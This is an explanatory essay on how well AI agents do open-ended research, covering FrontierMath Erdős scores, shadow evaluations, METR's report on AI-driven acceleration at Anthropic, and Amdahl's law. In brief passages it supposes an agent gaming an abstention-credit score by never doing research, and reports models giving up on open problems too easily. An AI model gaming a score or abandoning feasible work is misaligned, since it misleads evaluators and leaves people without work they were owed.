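| 17 of 68 (25%) | A solution by anyone, with or without AI, by 29 October 2026 | How many of the problems remain open, not how good any one system is |

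The five solutions in the second result don't give a success rate per attempt, because Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. A reader who saw only the solutions would not know about these failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved conjecture.

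The 17 in the last row come from a list of solved problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October. The list includes other people's successes but not their failed attempts, so it has the fault Tao described. Epoch AI doesn't count these solutions towards any model's score.

Even the result of the fixed-budget run depended on excluding a solution. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI calculated the model's costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, and attempts that seemed to cost $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra had solved a third conjecture in this run, number 1, but Adamczewski and Bloom removed that solution from the score because its actual cost of $405 was over budget.

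The correction is reasonable but imperfect. Astra could check its remaining budget during the run, but the tool showed about $140 left when it had already spent the full $300. If Astra had seen the correct balance, it might have worked faster and solved more within the limit. Adamczewski and Bloom considered discarding the whole run but kept it. They disclosed the problem, so readers who disagree with the correction can count the third solution and get 4%.

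### The pilot runs of the shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues also left out the two pilot runs without extended reasoning, because they thought the resulting papers were too poor to justify asking the human authors for reviews.

In this case, leaving out the pilots doesn't make the agents look better, because the main runs failed too. Neither of the two graded runs succeeded, and counting both pilots and the Codex rerun as failures would make it no successes in five. Besides these five, the team ran an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, which couldn't work effectively with the scaffold, and dry runs at the maximum reasoning setting, in which the agents often ran out of time. The team used what it learned to pick a better model and setting. That should have raised the agents' chances in the main runs, which makes the two rejections more convincing.

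The team judged the pilots itself, which is a weakness. An outside expert might have found something of value in a paper the team dismissed, though this seems unlikely. Sending the pilots and the main papers to Africa and Nguyen without labels would also have tested the graders. If they had preferred the main papers, that would have been evidence that their scores reflect quality and not just a dislike of AI writing.

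The two main agents also had no option to abstain, so their results include every paper they finished in the main runs. The developers of AI Scientist-v2 chose which papers to submit and could leave out any that looked weak. The agents' lack of success in two shadow evaluations is therefore not comparable to AI Scientist-v2's one success in three workshop submissions, and wouldn't be even if both had been judged by the same standard.

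### What should an honest "no result" score?

A researcher who has nothing worth publishing can say so and save everyone else's time. If evaluators give an agent zero both for admitting this and for submitting a bad paper, it has no reason to be honest. Its best strategy is to always submit something, in case the reviewers like it.

Evaluators could give partial credit for honestly reporting no result. Suppose an accepted paper earns 1 point, a rejected one earns 0, and an honest "no result" earns $s$. An agent that believes its paper has a chance $p$ of acceptance gets the best average score by submitting only when $p > s$. With $s = 0.2$, it should submit any paper it thinks has more than a 20% chance of acceptance. But an agent that never does research would earn 0.2 on every task, twice the average score of one that always submits and succeeds 10% of the time.

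Models give up too easily. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* post, which covers a different set of unsolved problems, reports that in early trials GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think sometimes gave up when they recognised that a problem was open. AI systems have since solved important open problems, so a problem being unsolved is a poor reason to stop.

It is better to report abstentions separately, because a success rate alone doesn't show how many bad papers an agent submits. Suppose two agents each attempt 20 research questions. One submits 20 papers, of which four are good. The other submits five, of which four are good, and reports no result on the remaining 15 questions. Both have a success rate of 20%, but only 20% of the first agent's papers are good, compared with 80% of the second's. If an expert needs two days to review each paper, reviewing the first agent's work takes 40 days and reviewing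 the second's takes ten.

A "no result" also needs evidence. An agent that gives up after five hours of small tests has learned much less than one that has tried several strong approaches at full scale. Evaluators could ask for a short report listing what the agent tried, the smallest effect each test could have detected and why the agent stopped. An expert could then judge whether stopping was reasonable. The detector agent could have used such a report to describe its failed signals, which were of some interest to Nguyen, without claiming that no signal could work.

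Sometimes "no result" is the best answer an agent can give. Adamczewski and Bloom note Epoch AI's estimate that 10–40% of the problems in its other set can't be solved in the required form. An agent that keeps working on one of these wastes its budget, but evaluators can't tell which problems these are. The Erdős benchmark accepts a disproof as well as a proof, so a false conjecture still has a correct answer. This mostly avoids the difficulty, but most open-ended research questions have no such safeguard.

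### How often do people abandon their projects?

Agents should not have to finish every project if human researchers don't. Conference statistics cover only submitted papers, so they don't measure how often people give up. If research groups abandoned half of their projects before submission and a conference accepted a quarter of the rest, only one project in eight would end in an accepted paper. An agent that had to submit a paper for every question would look worse than these researchers even if it were equally good.

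The choice of questions adds to the problem, because Kirgis and colleagues took theirs from high-quality papers that human teams had already finished. Similar projects that teams had abandoned could not have entered the study. Human teams therefore finished a paper on every question studied, but this record doesn't show how often good researchers fail on questions that looked equally promising at the start.

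This selection also helps the agents, because at least one team had already found a productive approach to each question. A question from an abandoned project might have no good answer. To measure the human rate, evaluators could ask research groups to register projects when they begin, then follow each one to its end. They could then give agents a mix of the finished and abandoned questions, let them report no result, and see whether they abandon the same ones the researchers did.

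## How much of AI research is open-ended?

The failures in the shadow evaluations matter less to the pace of AI development if most progress can come from work that a program can score. Nobody has measured what share of AI research is open-ended, and the share shrinks whenever researchers find a way to score something new. Agents already do well on work that can be scored or checked, and sometimes beat people at it. People disagree about how much faster AI can improve if agents stay poor at open-ended research.

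### Where agents succeed

In May 2026, agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiment ran a large automated search over ways to train the small NanoGPT model. Kirgis and colleagues list the experiment among several cases where agents beat expert human performance.

Small improvements can account for most of the progress on a task like this. If the contributions METR estimated for the contest multiply together, deeper changes contributed a factor of only about 1.5 to the 31-fold speedup.

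Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, from April 2026, worked on a problem closer to open-ended research. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for a person supervising an AI system more capable than they are. Several agents worked in parallel on better ways to train the strong model, and a program scored each method by how well that model performed afterwards. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the agents did better than people in a limited comparison.

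How to supervise a system that knows more than its supervisor is an open-ended question. Anthropic's researchers turned part of it into a scored task by choosing the measure themselves instead of leaving that choice to the agents. But the score can only be computed on questions with known answers. A training method that does well on those questions could still fail on questions nobody can answer, which matter most for supervision.

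Agents have also improved other agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and selects among them by their scores on two programming benchmarks. AIDE2, by the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop and keeps the changes that score better on separate benchmarks. These are small examples of self-improvement, though parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process stay fixed.

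The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a mixed case, because many come with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, but the others need a mathematician to read them and may contain errors. Problems with a reliable check can still be hard, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on FrontierMath Erdős shows.

All of these tasks offered some kind of check, as did the iPhone app that an agent built and published, but none of the checks covers everything a user might care about:

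| Work | What checks the result | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | A program that measures training speed and model quality | Whether the gains carry over to much larger models |
| Weak-to-strong researcher | The trained model's performance | Whether the method works where nobody knows the answer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE2 | Benchmark scores | Whether the improved agents are better at work without a benchmark |
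| iPhone app | Apple's approval | Faults that Apple misses, such as a sound switch that does nothing |
| Mathematics manuscripts | A proof checker for the Lean proofs, mathematicians for the rest | Whether a theorem was worth proving |

### The case that better scores are enough

Kirgis and colleagues cite Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) and Cunningham and colleagues (2026) as examples of forecasts in which AI systems soon do AI research themselves. But progress could become much faster even if agents don't run whole projects. A few researchers could choose the questions and leave the rest to thousands of agents. Many of the improvements AI companies want, such as cheaper training or higher benchmark scores, can be measured numerically. Each gain would produce a better model, which could find the next gain sooner.

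The best evidence for this view comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to the scores of unreleased models, data on training and about 15 interviews with key staff. In its November report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes the report at length. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

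METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting people, and much less through fully autonomous work. So agents may be able to double the pace of this kind of progress even though they still can't write a publishable paper alone. The size of the speedup surprised some experts. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

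METR also looked for limits on algorithms, compute and data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

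A more basic limitation is that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and both sides of this dispute expect agents to speed up progress on those. METR says that the index may therefore overstate the real improvement. Models could double their rate of improvement on the index without getting any better at choosing hypotheses, and the index would not show whether they had.

### The case that judgment sets the pace

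Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their colleagues at AI as Normal Technology accept that agents will bring quick gains wherever a program can verify success. For example, they say companies already use agents productively to make AI systems faster and cheaper. But they don't expect these gains to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

A strong argument that much of AI research is open-ended is that researchers often don't know what the next obstacle will be, so they can't set a score for overcoming it. For example, reinforcement-learning environments, where a model learns by trial and error, didn't seem clearly important until they proved useful for inference scaling, which means letting a model do more computation before it answers. Before then, an agent trying to improve established scores would have had little reason to build them.

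Someone who expects fast progress could reply that people needed to have this insight only once, and that agents could then build thousands of environments and test each by how much it improves a model. This reply works if good ideas are rare but give agents work for a long time, and is weaker if each new idea yields a few months of gains before researchers need another.

Other limits could slow progress even if agents learn to choose good questions. *AI as Normal Technology* mentions compute and data from real-world experiments. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to depend increasingly on whether companies can monitor their models well enough to trust them. A company that can't tell what its agents are doing may have to slow down even if their research is good.

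Kapoor and his colleagues call open-ended research an unresolved bottleneck, but say it is not yet clear whether such research lies on the critical path to recursive self-improvement.

### Amdahl's law

AI as Normal Technology bases part of its case on Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. It gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. Suppose a research project takes one unit of time, and agents can do a share $f$ of the work $s$ times faster. That share now takes $f/s$, and the remaining $1-f$ takes as long as before. The overall speedup is the old time divided by the new time:

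$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Suppose a 100-day project has 80 days of engineering and 20 days of choosing hypotheses and judging results. If agents do the engineering 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, a speedup of about 4.8. If only half of the original project is engineering, the project takes 50.5 days, and the speedup is about 2.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
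|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When judgment takes up 50% of a project, making agents another ten times faster adds almost nothing. AI as Normal Technology argues that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the other work would do little for the overall pace. But when judgment takes up only 1% of a project, as in the last row, a hundredfold speedup of the rest makes the whole project about 50 times faster.

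Judgment also takes up a larger share of the remaining time as everything else gets faster. In the project with 80 days of engineering, its share rises from 20% to 96%. OpenAI similarly warns that tasks which are hard to automate could constrain progress as they take up more of researchers' workloads, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

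METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't reveal how close Anthropic is to such a limit. If agents did half of the work 100 times faster, the company would already have nearly all the speedup it could get from faster agents. If they did three-quarters of the work three times faster, the overall speedup would also be 2, but it could still rise to 4. (Both calculations treat progress on benchmarks as if it were the speed of a project, which is a rough approximation.)

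### What the formula assumes

Amdahl's law assumes that the shares are fixed, meaning that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes quicker to do. In a post on Anthropic's productivity, which gives his own view and not that of his colleagues at METR, Thomas Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. Faster coding can then raise a company's code output only up to a ceiling. A reader of the post worked out that if the other work takes half of the time, the ceiling is double the original output. A company that writes far more code than that has probably either changed how it works or started writing code that it would not have bothered with before.

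OpenAI's researchers seem to be changing how they work. In August 2026, they ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but also to more available compute. The rise could mean that researchers are making more discoveries, or only that they are running more experiments for each one.

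The formula also assumes that more experiments can't stand in for better judgment. Sometimes they can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experienced researcher picks an approach that works 30% of the time, while an agent's pick works only 5% of the time. An agent that tries seven approaches has about the same chance of at least one success, since

$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%.$$

Experiments can therefore replace judgment about what to try only when their results are easy to evaluate, as they are in the speedrun but not in the detector question. The seven attempts also use about seven times as much compute as one, and OpenAI names compute as another possible constraint.

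The basic formula leaves out the time it takes to check agents' work. TechRadar lists research judgment and experiment planning among the things OpenAI's agents still do badly, and people often have to watch them closely. If people needed ten extra days to find and correct the agents' mistakes in the 100-day project, it would take 30.8 days instead of 20.8, and the speedup would fall from 4.8 to 3.2.

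Finally, the formula holds the speed of the remaining work constant. If agents also helped people choose hypotheses and judge results twice as fast, the 20 days would shrink to ten, and the overall speedup would rise from 4.8 to 9.3. In a company that has already automated most of its engineering, a modest improvement in research judgment would speed up research more than another tenfold increase in coding speed.

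### Who had the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from, and included their answers in its report of 18 November 2026. Infobae summarises the answers by team. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers (pretraining is the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. Models had helped to implement those ideas.

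For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, the pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the later stages that shape a model's behaviour) and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

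These accounts support the view that people still provide most of the direction. They also contain an early sign of change, though it comes from a single team and a few recollections. The second researcher's story doesn't fit well into Amdahl's two categories, because the person chose the idea and the agent rescued it. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at this kind of rescue when their first hypotheses ran into problems.

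OpenAI's staff think they are still better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention. One pretraining researcher said he had no confidence that this would last, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people must review before using it at scale.

All of this is self-reported. People tend to remember their own contributions better than anyone else's, and it is hard to tell who came up with an idea during a long conversation. OpenAI also decided what to publish. It might want to reassure the public that people are in charge, or to impress customers with what its agents can do, and these motives would distort the report in opposite directions. Companies also don't always document such contributions fully. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had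 helped train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the company's 81-page system card doesn't mention this.

The same staff value agents highly for other work. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months to keep the best coding agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, anyone who would make that trade must believe agents multiply each person's output by at least $1/0.6$, or about 1.7. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024.

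People give much larger numbers when asked directly about their productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

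According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also OpenAI's first public model with a formal risk rating of "high" for self-improvement, which concerns the ability to speed up the development of new AI. A model could earn that rating through engineering alone, so it doesn't conflict with what the researchers said about ideas.

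### The research that Claude "leads"

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". According to Infobae, this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the tasks in the index ran fully autonomously. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

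Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates this steep trend and calculates that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that the company could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. His calculation assumes that the remaining work is much like the work Claude already leads. If Anthropic's researchers handed over the most checkable tasks first, the remaining work will be harder.

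Even an index of 100% would not mean that Claude chooses the questions. Whoever writes the high-level prompt may already have made the most important decision. The agents in the shadow evaluations worked from such a prompt, so a measure of who did most of the task could credit an agent with leading a project that experts would reject.

The index also doesn't measure how much each piece of work improves the model. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Claude working alone accounts for less than a quarter of Anthropic's progress if the 26% is mainly routine work, but its effect could be larger if the 26% includes work that would otherwise have held up a whole team.
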